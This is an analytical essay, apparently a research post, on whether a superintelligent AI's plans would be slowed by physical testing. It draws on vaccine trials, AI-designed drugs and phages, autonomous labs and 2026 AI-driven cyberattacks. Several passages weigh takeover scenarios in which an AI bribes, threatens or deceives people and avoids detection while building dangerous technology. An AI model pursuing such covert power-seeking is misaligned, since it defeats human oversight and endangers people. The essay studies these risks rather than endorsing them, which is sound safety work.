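In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares list ways an AI could get by with fewer or faster tests. It might find the answer in old data, run many crude tests in parallel instead of one good one, or build a device that works whichever of its ten best guesses is true. It might also order a single bacterium that can make a whole set of drugs instead of ordering each drug separately. They compare this with space probes, which engineers pack with instruments because launching another is hard. They grant that even very intelligent reasoners must sometimes wait for results.

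Their main example is Einstein's general theory of relativity. Einstein completed it in November 1915, and astronomers first tested it on new data during an eclipse in May 1919. Careful thinkers could accept the theory before the eclipse because it already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. This is a good example of learning more from old observations. It is less useful for nanotechnology, because Einstein had to find unknown equations, whereas a designer of molecular machines already has the equations but can't solve them.

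*AGI Ruin* gives the theoretical limit on learning from tests. A yes-or-no result can at best rule out half of the remaining possibilities, so 20 perfectly chosen results could pick one design out of about a million. Luuk's model, in which a failed test rules out only one idea, is much more pessimistic. But the limit assumes that the right design is among the possibilities and that each test gives a clear answer. At Nottingham the tests gave hardly any answer, and an AI in the same position would first have to invent a better microscope.

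### How much room has evolution left?

Life is the strongest reason to expect that some kind of molecular machine would work. Algae are solar-powered factories that copy themselves, and their ribosomes build many different proteins from coded instructions. Proteins can direct the growth of harder materials such as bone and wood. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that a superintelligence could start by using these natural factories to make more precise tools.

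They also argue that evolution has left a lot of room for improvement. The forces that hold a folded protein in shape are much weaker than those that hold diamond together. Freitas has calculated that artificial blood cells with diamond or sapphire-like walls could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as natural ones of the same volume. Evolution could miss such designs because it works in small steps, each of which has to be useful. If an improvement needs five genes together, and each is present in 10% of a population, only one individual in 100,000 will have all five. In giraffes, the nerve from the brain to the throat still runs down the neck to the heart and back, a detour of about fifteen feet, because a direct route would need several changes at once.

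Other writers think evolution has done better than this. Bacteria may already be close to some physical limits, such as in how efficiently they use energy. In *re: Yudkowsky on biological materials*, bhauth answers several of Yudkowsky's examples. Yudkowsky had doubted that stronger bones would help an animal much if its muscles tore first. bhauth replies that stronger material would be an advantage because it would allow lighter bones, so natural selection would have favored it. Yudkowsky and Soares count only three kinds of freely rotating wheel in all of life, and bhauth adds the rotating motors that some proteins use to repair DNA.

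Both sides can be right because they are talking about different qualities. Diamond is far stronger than protein, but a good self-copying machine also has to collect energy, find raw materials and copy itself without too many mistakes. Bacteria have had billions of years to get good at these things. The example of life is most convincing for machines made of proteins, and less convincing the more a design differs from them.

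One of titotal's readers therefore suggested that highly engineered bacteria would be dangerous enough without any diamond. Another objected that this changed the subject, and compared it to a passenger who keeps predicting that a ship will sink because its boilers will explode, then predicts that it will hit a sandbar when an expert finds the boilers sound. The passenger might still be right, the objector argued, but we should trust the prediction a little less. A defender of Yudkowsky replied that his real claim was more like a warning about a saboteur, with the boilers only an example. The objector has the better case, because people usually choose the example they think most convincing, so its failure counts at least slightly against the general claim.

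### Would it take a year?

The argument over testing came up again in 2025, in the comments on "Foom and Doom", an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes. One commenter granted that some technology might free a superintelligence from human supply chains, but argued that developing it would take at least a year of real-world experiments, and that the AI would depend on human industry until then. The commenter considered game-playing AIs a poor guide because they can fail millions of times with almost no consequences.

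Byrnes answered that an AI would not need exotic nanotechnology. It could earn or steal money, break into computers, and hire, bribe, persuade or threaten people to act for it. He then imagined that everyone had died and one AI as clever as John von Neumann remained. It ran on a solar-powered chip and controlled two robots remotely. It could collect more chips and solar panels from empty houses, build more robots and eventually restart industry. The commenter objected that the power grid would fail within days, but Byrnes pointed out that his AI did not use the grid. The commenter then agreed that it could rebuild supply chains, though painfully and slowly.

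By the end, they disagreed mainly about time. Byrnes made a good case that an AI does not need nanotechnology to be dangerous, but his alternative is mostly hacking and getting people to do things. His case is a reason not to feel safe just because nanotechnology is hard, but it doesn't support the claim that invention makes persuasion unnecessary.

Nobody has a good estimate of the year itself. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* proposes a way to get one. Researchers would choose a precisely defined technology, specify how many AIs there are, how fast they run and what equipment they have, and then estimate how long the AIs would take to develop it.

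### The four questions

People have designed many molecular machines from theory alone, and a superintelligence could surely improve on those designs. It could probably go furthest with proteins, because there is a lot of data on them. For diamond, even the simplest step still rests on conflicting simulations.

The main uncertainty is how much testing the AI would need. Yudkowsky mentioned laboratories that could deliver within 72 hours. A week has room for only two of these deliveries in sequence, so his timetable works only if nearly every design succeeds the first time. If the AI needed fifty rounds in sequence, deliveries alone would take 150 days. Later rounds might be much faster, because molecular machines work quickly and the AI could run its own tests once it controlled some.

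Molecular nanotechnology would be extremely cheap once developed, since it would make copies of itself out of common materials, but developing it would be expensive. An AI that could not design everything correctly in advance would need microscopes, vacuum chambers, and either skilled people or robots to prepare samples. titotal points out that the AI could not yet use nanotechnology to build any of this.

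The more tests the AI has to run, the more persuading it has to do. In the one-week version, a single helper mixes some vials and never learns why. A year of experiments would require a laboratory whose staff, suppliers and funders kept cooperating, and the AI would have to predict whether any of them would become suspicious. titotal thinks people would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping such a project if they looked for it. An AI that already ran an automated laboratory with its owner's approval would have far fewer people to convince.

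## Vaccines, drugs and genomes: fast design and slow testing

The American biotechnology company Moderna took two days to design its COVID-19 vaccine. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020 (some accounts say 10 January), and Moderna finalised its design on 13 January, according to the fact-checking site Gigafact. US regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A superintelligence could have saved at most two days on the design, so the case shows what an inventor still has to wait for when design is fast.

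The vaccine contains messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The body's cells follow the instructions and make one piece of the virus, the spike protein, which the immune system then learns to recognise. Moderna could write the instructions from the published sequence without growing the virus.

### From sequence to authorisation

Moderna finished its first batch for human trials on 7 February and shipped it on 24 February. The first volunteer received a dose on 16 March. The large trial began on 27 July, according to the review article *SARS-CoV-2*. The US emergency authorisation came on 18 December, according to Health Desk, a service that answers journalists' questions about health.

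| Stage | Dates in 2020 | Days | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designing the vaccine | 11 to 13 January | 2 | 0.6% |
| Making the first batch | 13 January to 7 February | 25 | 7% |
| Getting the batch ready to ship | 7 to 24 February | 17 | 5% |
| Preparing the first trial | 24 February to 16 March | 21 | 6% |
| Early trials | 16 March to 27 July | 133 | 39% |
| Large trial and official review | 27 July to 18 December | 144 | 42% |

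If the design had taken no time at all, the authorisation could have come on 16 December.

Researchers used the early trials to settle questions that nobody could settle by calculation. The first trial tested three doses in 45 adults, with two injections four weeks apart. After the first injection, fewer than half of the volunteers had antibodies that could block the virus in one laboratory test, but all of them did after the second. At the highest dose, three of the 14 people who had a second injection suffered severe side effects. Moderna used the middle dose in the large trial. A better reasoner might have guessed that dose from earlier vaccines, but would have had little reason to trust the guess, because nobody has reliable equations for the immune system.

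Some of the waiting was avoidable. A volunteer needed about six weeks to receive both injections and respond to them, which accounts for about a third of the 133 days before the large trial. The rest went to tasks such as enrolling more people, studying the results and preparing the next stage. A bolder planner could have overlapped more of this work, at greater risk to the volunteers.

The large trial was slow for a different reason. It gave 30,000 adults either the vaccine or a placebo, as the review *mRNA vaccines* describes, and then the researchers had to wait for some of them to catch the disease in everyday life. A vaccine's efficacy is

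1 − (rate of illness with the vaccine ÷ rate of illness with the placebo)

so if 100 people fall ill in the placebo group and 6 in an equally large vaccine group, the efficacy is 94%, which is about what Moderna found. Suppose the researchers need 150 cases in a placebo group of 15,000 people, and 0.3% of the group fall ill each month. That is 45 cases a month, so they have to wait more than three months. They could halve the wait by doubling the number of volunteers, which takes money, or by running the trial where the disease is about to spread, which takes a good forecast.

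Researchers could also have deliberately exposed vaccinated volunteers to the virus, as some people proposed in 2020. This might have shown within weeks whether a vaccine worked. The main obstacle was ethical, so anyone who wanted to run such a trial would have had to persuade regulators and the public to allow it.

The two days of design also depended on years of earlier testing. Since 2015, Moderna had enrolled more than 2,000 people in nine trials of other messenger RNA vaccines, and scientists had learned from related coronaviruses how to hold the spike protein in the right shape. Without such earlier work, even a very intelligent inventor could not expect the first design to work so well.

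### An AI-designed drug

Most new drugs have less of a head start than this vaccine did. Rentosertib is a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and has no known cause. The company Insilico Medicine used AI to choose which protein the drug should block and then to design the molecule.

BiopharmaTrend, a drug industry news site, summarises the June 2025 results of the first trial to test whether the drug helps patients. Researchers gave 71 patients at 22 sites in China either a placebo or the drug on one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. On average, the amount of air patients could force out after a full breath rose by 98.4 millilitres in those who took the highest daily dose all at once and fell by 20.3 millilitres in those on the placebo.

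That is a promising difference, but each of the four groups had only about 18 patients. A common rule of thumb says that to have an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size *δ*, a trial needs about

16 × (*σ*/*δ*)²

patients in each group, where *σ* measures how much results vary from patient to patient. If *σ* is 180 millilitres (a made-up but plausible figure) and the drug really is worth 119, the trial should have about 37 patients per group, twice as many as it had. If the drug were twice as effective, about nine would be enough.

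A superintelligence could therefore make testing cheaper by designing much better drugs. But if a disease progresses over months, patients would still have to take the drug long enough for a difference to show. Researchers would also still need many people to find rare side effects, however well the drug worked. If a drug seriously harms one person in a thousand, researchers need to give it to about 3,000 people to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case.

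AJMC, a medical news outlet, reported that rentosertib's investigators want longer trials with more varied patients from around the world. It also reported that the data on patients' quality of life were largely inconclusive, although coughing improved at the highest dose. In *AI Meets IPF*, published alongside the results, members of the team wrote that no drug discovered with AI had yet completed clinical testing. There was therefore no track record for judging how often such drugs succeed in the final phase.

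The success rate matters a great deal because failed trials account for much of the time and money spent on drug development. Suppose that testing a drug takes six years and that one drug in ten succeeds. A company that tests one drug at a time will wait 60 years on average for a success. If better design raises the rate to one in two, the average wait falls to 12 years, even though each drug still takes six years to test. Even if every drug succeeded, the company would still have to wait those six years.

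Real companies avoid the 60-year wait by testing many drugs at once, so better design would mostly save them money. In the same example, a company that wants a 94% chance of at least one success within six years must test 27 drugs at the old success rate and only four at the new one. A superintelligence with a small budget would gain more from that saving than a rich government would.

### Virus genomes written by a language model

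AI can now design things more complicated than a single molecule. King, Driscoll and colleagues used their AI model, Evo, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria (*Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, 2026; first released in 2025). Evo works like the language models behind chatbots, but it was trained on DNA sequences, including more than two million bacteriophage genomes.

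The team started from a well-studied natural phage whose genome is 5,386 letters long. Even in a genome this simple, a single wrong letter can kill the virus. Intelligibberish's *AI Writes First Functional Virus Genomes from Scratch* (2026) reports that 16 of the 285 designs the team tested produced working phages. McCarty's *AI-Designed Phages* explains that earlier genomes from Evo had existed only on a computer, so nobody knew whether any of them would have worked.

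A success rate of 5.6% is high for this problem. DNA has four letters, so there are about 10³²⁴³ possible sequences of that length, and almost none of them would work. The model did nearly all of the searching before the laboratory work began. Some of its designs also went beyond small changes to the original phage. One used a packaging protein from a distant relative, and a mixture of the new phages killed bacteria that had become resistant to the natural one.

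The 94% of designs that failed took up little of the team's time, because bacteria grow quickly and researchers can test many phages side by side. At that success rate, an inventor needs about 18 attempts on average to succeed. If each attempt took 12 weeks, like the rentosertib trial, and the inventor could make only one at a time, the average wait would be about four years.

The phages were also easier to design than many inventions, because their genomes are tiny, the model had millions of examples to learn from, and the team had a working template. If the model made errors at the same rate in a genome ten times as long, and the errors were independent, only about one design in three trillion would work. Better models will make fewer errors, and AI design is still improving quickly. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*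 reported that general-purpose models had designed proteins for five targets, with laboratory evidence of binding. Researchers still had to test the designs in the laboratory to find out which were good.

### Do robots shorten the wait?

Laboratories run by AI are the most direct attempt to speed up that last step. Smith, Wong and colleagues describe the best-documented example in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*. OpenAI's model GPT-5 designed experiments for a robotic laboratory at the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The aim was to find a cheaper recipe for making a protein without living cells, in a mixture of ingredients taken from broken-up bacteria. GPT-5 chose the recipes, robots mixed them and measured the results, and the model used those results to choose the next batch.

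| Round | Plates of tests | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 had only its general knowledge |
| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Extra ingredients, many of them GPT-5's suggestions |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, computing tools, the previous record-holders' paper and better starting materials |
| 5 | 62 | Results from round 4 |
| 6 | 128 | A different way of choosing among GPT-5's designs |

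In six months, the system tested about 36,000 recipes. The best one made a gram of protein for $422, compared with the previous record of $698, and produced 27% more protein per litre. The gain may not carry over to other products. When the team tried one of its good recipes on twelve other proteins, it produced only six in amounts large enough to detect with a standard method.

It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the model's reasoning. The largest improvement came in round 4, when GPT-5 got its new tools and the record-holders' paper, but the staff improved the starting materials at the same time. Smith and colleagues also compare their result with the previous record, not with a simpler search program using the same robots. But GPT-5 had suggested several of the record-holders' key ingredients before it had access to their paper.

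GPT-5 also helped by pointing out, in its notes from the first round, that repeats of the same test differed by more than 40%. The staff changed some of the solutions so the robots could measure them out more precisely, and the typical variation fell to 17%. By the rule of thumb for trials, detecting a 10% difference between two recipes takes about 256 repeats of each when the variation is 40%, but only about 46 when it is 17%. An inventor who notices a problem like this can save more tests than one who picks slightly better recipes.

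The robots mostly ran more tests at once rather than shortening the test cycle. Each test usually needed 20 hours for the protein to form, so 36,000 tests in sequence would have taken 82 years. The last three rounds took two months, or about 20 days each, and the 20 hours of protein formation made up only 4% of each round. The rest included preparing materials, loading them and waiting for busy machines.

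The cycle could therefore be much shorter. If only the chemistry had taken time, all six rounds would have fitted into five days. Even the 20 hours were not completely fixed, because some plates got only six hours, with shaking. The delays in this kind of work came mainly from how it was organised, and a superintelligence with enough robots could probably remove most of them. It could not remove the wait in the vaccine trial, where volunteers' bodies took six weeks to respond.

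Other laboratories are automating a wider range of work. Sina's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026) reports that AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, coordinates more than 20 kinds of instrument and has run experiments with over 11,000 steps. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) reports that an AI system in Sweden has made new discoveries about yeast by forming its own questions, recommending experiments and learning from the results.

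These systems still need people. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the instructions the robots followed to carry out GPT-5's designs, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that laboratory work involves practical details that need experienced operators. Fast experiments can also give inaccurate results. Sisson's *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (2026) gives the example of the A-Lab, an automated laboratory for making new materials, whose researchers had to correct their published results.

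Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, adds that biomedical tests are often only partly informative. A drug may fail in a trial because the idea behind it was wrong, the dose was too low or the researchers chose the wrong patients, and the result may not show which. The inventor then has to run more tests, and faster robots help only if those tests don't involve waiting for patients.

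### Can AI lend someone a pair of hands?

An AI without a robotic laboratory would need people to do its experiments, and skilled people may be hard to recruit. Recruiting would be much easier if the AI could guide almost anyone through the work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked on laboratory tasks for eight weeks without a teacher. About half, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the others had only the internet.

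AI made no clear difference to how many people finished the core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI finished them, compared with five of the 76 without it. Subject experts and superforecasters had expected 27% to succeed with AI and 12% without. AI did help people get further through the intermediate steps. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the data are consistent with anything from a slight disadvantage to a 2.6-fold improvement. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because copying a hand movement is easier than following a description of one.

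The results look very different for work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and that they beat experts on three of the four sets of problems where a comparison was possible. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, wanted a laboratory trial because by early 2025 one model was already outscoring 94% of experts on written troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. High scores on written questions did not make novices competent in the laboratory.

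The trial is weak evidence about a superintelligence, which could be a far better teacher than the models of 2025. So few people finished that a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. A superintelligence could also hire someone who already had the skills, but persuasion would then be harder because there are fewer such people and they are more likely to understand what they are making.

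### What if the inventor skips the safety trials?

In Moderna's case, the first volunteer got an injection 65 days after the sequence appeared. Trials in people and official review took the remaining 277 days, or 81% of the total. Clinical trials are slow largely because societies want to protect patients. One could object that they are a poor guide to dangerous inventions, since someone who intended harm would not run them.

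The objection is largely right about safety, but trials also tell the maker whether the thing works.

| Cause of delay | For a medicine | For someone who intends harm |
|---|---|---|
| Permission from regulators and ethics committees | Needed | Disappears |
| Checking for side effects | Needed | Disappears |
| Proof that convinces other people | Needed | Disappears, unless the maker wants to use the invention as a threat |
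| Making the thing correctly | Needed | Remains |
| Finding out whether it works | Needed | Remains, unless the maker accepts a high risk of failure |

Several of the failures and delays in this section had nothing to do with safety rules. Most of the AI-designed phages did not work, even though a skilled team made them with a model trained on millions of examples. GPT-5's search for a cheaper recipe involved no patients and still took six rounds. The novices did not need approval for each attempt, but nearly all of them failed to finish. These problems came from knowing too little about biology or lacking the skill to work with it, and people with bad intentions would face them too.

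Secrecy also makes it harder to learn whether an invention works. Moderna could recruit 30,000 people for a trial and publish the results for others to check. A secret project would have to rely on indirect evidence, and might find out only when it used the invention. If the invention failed without anyone noticing, the project could try again. But if a failure would expose the project, it would have only one chance, so a cautious superintelligence would have good reason to do more testing first.

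The objection is strongest for defence. Even if people have AI inventors of their own, as Barak and Edelman expect, and both sides can design something in two days, only the defenders have to show that their vaccine or drug is safe before giving it to millions of healthy people. Moderna's vaccine took 342 days even at an emergency pace.

Defenders can reduce this disadvantage in several ways. The length of a safety trial is partly a choice, and regulators could reasonably accept less evidence if a disease were killing enough people. Factories can start production before the trial ends, as they did in 2020. Some countermeasures, such as masks and cleaner indoor air, don't have to wait for a clinical trial. Governments would have to plan ahead for most of these steps, but none of them depends on a smarter inventor.

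### The four questions

Designers got furthest by thought alone with the vaccine, but they still started with a measurement, the genetic sequence of a real virus. AI is now very good at proposing molecules and small genomes that have a fair chance of working. It is much worse at predicting which of them will work, and worst at predicting what they will do in a human body.

One test cycle took less than a day of chemistry for the protein recipes, six weeks for a response to two injections, and 12 weeks for the lung drug. A superintelligence could reduce the number of cycles, and robots could remove many of the gaps between them. Until someone develops a reliable substitute for tests in patients, though, researchers will still have to wait for the body to respond.

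Developing a vaccine was expensive even where designing it was cheap. Clinical Trials Arena reports that CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, paid for Moderna's first batch. Moderna (2021) told the US Congress that it then adapted its facilities, bought supplies and hired staff with government support. By the end of 2020 it had delivered 17.8 million doses, enough for two doses each for under 3% of Americans. Robots do not necessarily make research cheap. Smith and colleagues found that ingredients and other supplies, rather than staff, make up most of the cost of experiments in automated laboratories. A smarter inventor would save money in such laboratories mainly by needing fewer tests.

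The vaccine also required a lot of forecasting and persuasion. Moderna and the government had to spend money on production before they knew whether the vaccine worked, tens of thousands of volunteers had to agree to an injection that might be a placebo, regulators had to accept the results, and then millions of people had to agree to take it. A harmful project could do without most of this cooperation, but it would still need skilled workers who did not report it, or access to a robotic laboratory whose owner did not notice what was being made there.

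## Claude Mythos and software attacks in 2026

An attacker can test a software attack by running a program, which often takes seconds or minutes and needs no laboratory, factory or patients. If one attempt in 18 works, as with the AI-designed phages, the average wait for a success is about three hours at ten minutes an attempt, compared with about four years at 12 weeks an attempt.

The tests are also unusually reliable, because a copy of a program behaves almost exactly like the original, whereas a chemist's simulation only approximates real molecules. An attacker can practise on the copy in private, then duplicate a working attack with almost no effort. Software is therefore where the invention argument should be most likely to hold, and even Luuk accepts that the wait for tests matters little in digital work.

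### The model Anthropic held back

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose AI model, and decided not to release it to the public. The company wrote in *Project Glasswing* (2026) that AI models could now beat all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, and promised them up to $100 million in credits for using it. The programme, also called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders fix their software before attackers got similar models.

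To break into a computer through its software, an attacker has to find a flaw, which is a mistake in a program that someone could misuse, and then build an exploit, which is a program that takes advantage of the flaw. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was a large improvement at both. It found a flaw that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. It found another in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem. Running the line that many times had not been enough, because someone still had to work out what to test.

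The gain in building exploits was even clearer. Anthropic repeated an experiment in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had tried to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser and succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview built 181 working exploits.

By 22 May, Anthropic and its roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity. While testing the model, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier.

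### How big was the leap?

Anthropic had an interest in making its model sound impressive, so outside checks matter. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measured skill at building exploits. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

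It was harder to tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above in May. But Project Glasswing also brought a surge in spending, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if people had used them to search as hard. Mozilla thought the model was as good as elite human researchers, but it found no entirely new kinds of flaw.

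Mythos Preview achieved much less with curl, a data transfer program whose code many people and several AI tools had already checked. It found one low-severity flaw, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did better than the earlier tools. This is only one program, but it looks like a case of diminishing returns, since a better searcher gains little once others have found most of the flaws. Many weaker searchers working in parallel can also make up for some of their lack of skill, as the ten laboratories did in the earlier example. Epoch AI thinks the model's practical advantage in finding flaws may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

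Tests against whole networks also had mixed results. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the UK's AI Security Institute reported a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. But Quinn reported for the news site Digit that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public on 9 June as Claude Fable 5. According to Fortune (2026), its safeguards block requests in high-risk areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and a weaker model answers most of them instead. Selected users could get the same model with fewer restrictions, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes how the company gave more defenders indirect access to Mythos 5 in August. They could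 have it scan their own code and suggest fixes, but could not ask it for an exploit.

These controls work only while nobody else offers a similar model without them. In June, Anthropic said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it expected many other AI companies to have such models within six to 12 months.

### What attackers achieved

Attackers were already using AI models less capable than Mythos. On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combined software that security professionals had built to test their own defences with cheap open models or access that resellers sold illegally. This let them work faster, search more thoroughly and spend less.

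The attacks involved little invention. The NCSC said that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel", and that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. The attacks were also easy to detect, though the agency warned that this might change if the toolmakers started to care about stealth.

Attackers could still reach important targets through old weaknesses. They reportedly used one of the tools to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using the tool. The title of the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* suggests that the agency was more worried by December.

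In these attacks, as in the persuasion experiments, AI's advantage came mainly from speed and volume. An attacker who can get in with a forgotten password has no reason to invent a new attack. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly through basic means such as reusing exposed credentials.

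The autumn's attacks therefore provide little evidence about what a superintelligence could invent. But they show that it might not need to invent anything to break into many organisations, and that attackers using ordinary models were already a serious problem.

### Where the returns diminish

Once attacks are much faster than the defence, making them even faster helps the attacker less and less. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) covers flaws for which a fix existed but many users had not yet installed it. In an older analysis of 25 such flaws, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16. Mythos Preview built its first working exploit for a part of Firefox in just under an hour, and eight in about 12 hours. It also built eight for Windows, at an average cost of about $2,000 each.

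Xiao and colleagues compared this with a service that installs Windows updates across an organisation. It typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of the computers, and it forces them to restart on day 11. An attacker who needs 30 days to build an exploit is too late for a computer that restarts on day 11. One who needs 12 hours has ten and a half days to use it. One who needs a minute is 720 times faster but gains only half a day more.

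If the organisation installed every fix within a day, the 12-hour attacker would have 12 hours left and the one-minute attacker nearly 24. Faster patching would make extra speed more valuable again, but both attackers would have far less time than before.

A secret flaw gives the attacker more time because nobody is working on a fix, but somebody else may find it. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each secret flaw has a 20% chance every month of being discovered and fixed, independently of the others. An attacker with one flaw then has about a 26% chance that it still works after six months. With ten flaws, the chance that at least one still works is 95%, and with 20 it is 99.8%, so the first ten help the attacker far more than the next ten. If one update removed all the flaws together, having 20 would be little better than having one.

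Differences between targets also limit attackers. An exploit usually works only on particular versions of a program, and the attacker still has to find suitable targets, reach them and avoid detection. This used to take a lot of skilled labour for each target. It would limit a superintelligence less, because a superintelligence could run many copies of itself and have each study a different organisation. Many organisations also use the same software, so a single flaw can expose many of them.

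**Physical systems** limit attackers more, although they are often easier to break into. Xiao and colleagues point out that industrial equipment and medical devices can be slow to receive fixes because they have to keep running or wait for scheduled maintenance. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. But attackers can't easily get a copy of a particular power station to practice on, as they can with Windows, so they may have to guess how its equipment and operators will respond.

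Breaking into a factory's computers also gives an attacker control of only the machines already there. Somebody or something still has to supply materials and make repairs. A superintelligence that wanted to run an economy, not just disrupt one, would need many of the same people or robots as in the earlier cases.

### Did the defenders keep up?

Barak and Edelman expected people to keep up with a hostile AI by using their own AI tools. Project Glasswing is a good test of part of that claim, because defenders had the stronger model first. Anthropic publishes counts of the flaws its models have found in open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The figures for 2 November 2026 show where the backlog formed.

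| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that Claude models found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, including 3,225 sent directly by Anthropic | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Anthropic says that human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and that it had confirmed many it did not yet have the capacity to report. Even after maintainers fix a flaw, computers remain vulnerable to it until their owners install the new version.

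In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Patrick Garrity counts only 217 fixes and calls the result a "staggering failure". He also reports that curl's maintainers rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess the other nine. A maintainer may spend hours on a poor report before finding that there is no flaw.

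Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, explains that the 217 fixes are only those with a particular status in Anthropic's list, and that the broader count is 629. Neither number includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft found and quietly fixed in their own products. VulnCheck also has a commercial interest in the argument because it sells data on software flaws, but its criticism of the burden on maintainers is still sound. Cornelißen runs a much smaller project that checks every finding carefully before reporting it, and maintainers had fixed 80% of its 120 findings.

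Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the security work in the JavaScript ecosystem, a large family of tools for building websites. One group that coordinates such work stopped for almost three weeks in the autumn to let its volunteers rest. No emergency arose during the pause, but a determined attacker might have exploited it.

Defenders did much better when the same organisation owned the code and could fix it. Companies using an Anthropic security tool with a weaker model fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that the maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand in October. At the start of November, officials had not yet seen exploitation rise in line with the number of flaws being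 found. VulnCheck likewise found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws whose discovery was credited to Anthropic.

This is partly encouraging for Barak and Edelman. AI helped defenders find flaws at least as fast as attackers could, and there was nothing like a general collapse of security in the first seven months. But the defenders' AI could not make other people review reports, write fixes or install them. David Chismon of the NCSC explains this imbalance by citing the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems while defenders have political ones. If that is right, better invention helps attackers more directly, because defenders also have to persuade people.

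The imbalance need not last. Once everyone has installed the fix for a flaw, that flaw is permanently gone and attackers have to find another. Developers can also use AI to check programs before releasing them, or rewrite old ones in programming languages that prevent whole classes of mistakes. A serious weakness in the mathematics of encryption, such as one in lattice cryptography, would be harder to fix because many systems would have to change together.

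Glasswing was also an easier test than an attack by a superintelligence would be. The defenders had the strongest model, and its maker restricted what others could do with it. If a superintelligence attacked, defenders would need comparable AI that they could trust, and enough time to use it. The experience of 2026 suggests that time would be harder to get than the AI for old and neglected systems, but perhaps easier for software whose owners can update it in hours.

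### How much hacking depends on deceiving people?

Many break-ins begin with a trick, such as a fake message that gets someone to reveal a password. Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* gives a rough idea of how common this was before models like Mythos existed. In the year to October 2024, attackers first got in through stolen credentials in about 22% of breaches, software flaws in 20% and fake messages in 16%. About 60% involved a human element, which includes mistakes as well as deception.

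The share of breaches that depended on deception was therefore probably between 16% and 60%. The range is wide because attackers who used a stolen password may have tricked someone into revealing it months earlier, or bought it from someone who had. Even at 60%, two breaches in five would not have depended on deception, and an AI that was poor at deceiving people could have concentrated on those.

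AI may have raised that share since then by making flaws easier to exploit. The NCSC says that a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now be found in minutes. But attackers choose the easiest way in. If defenders fix most of their software, tricking employees may become the best remaining option, and persuasion would matter more.

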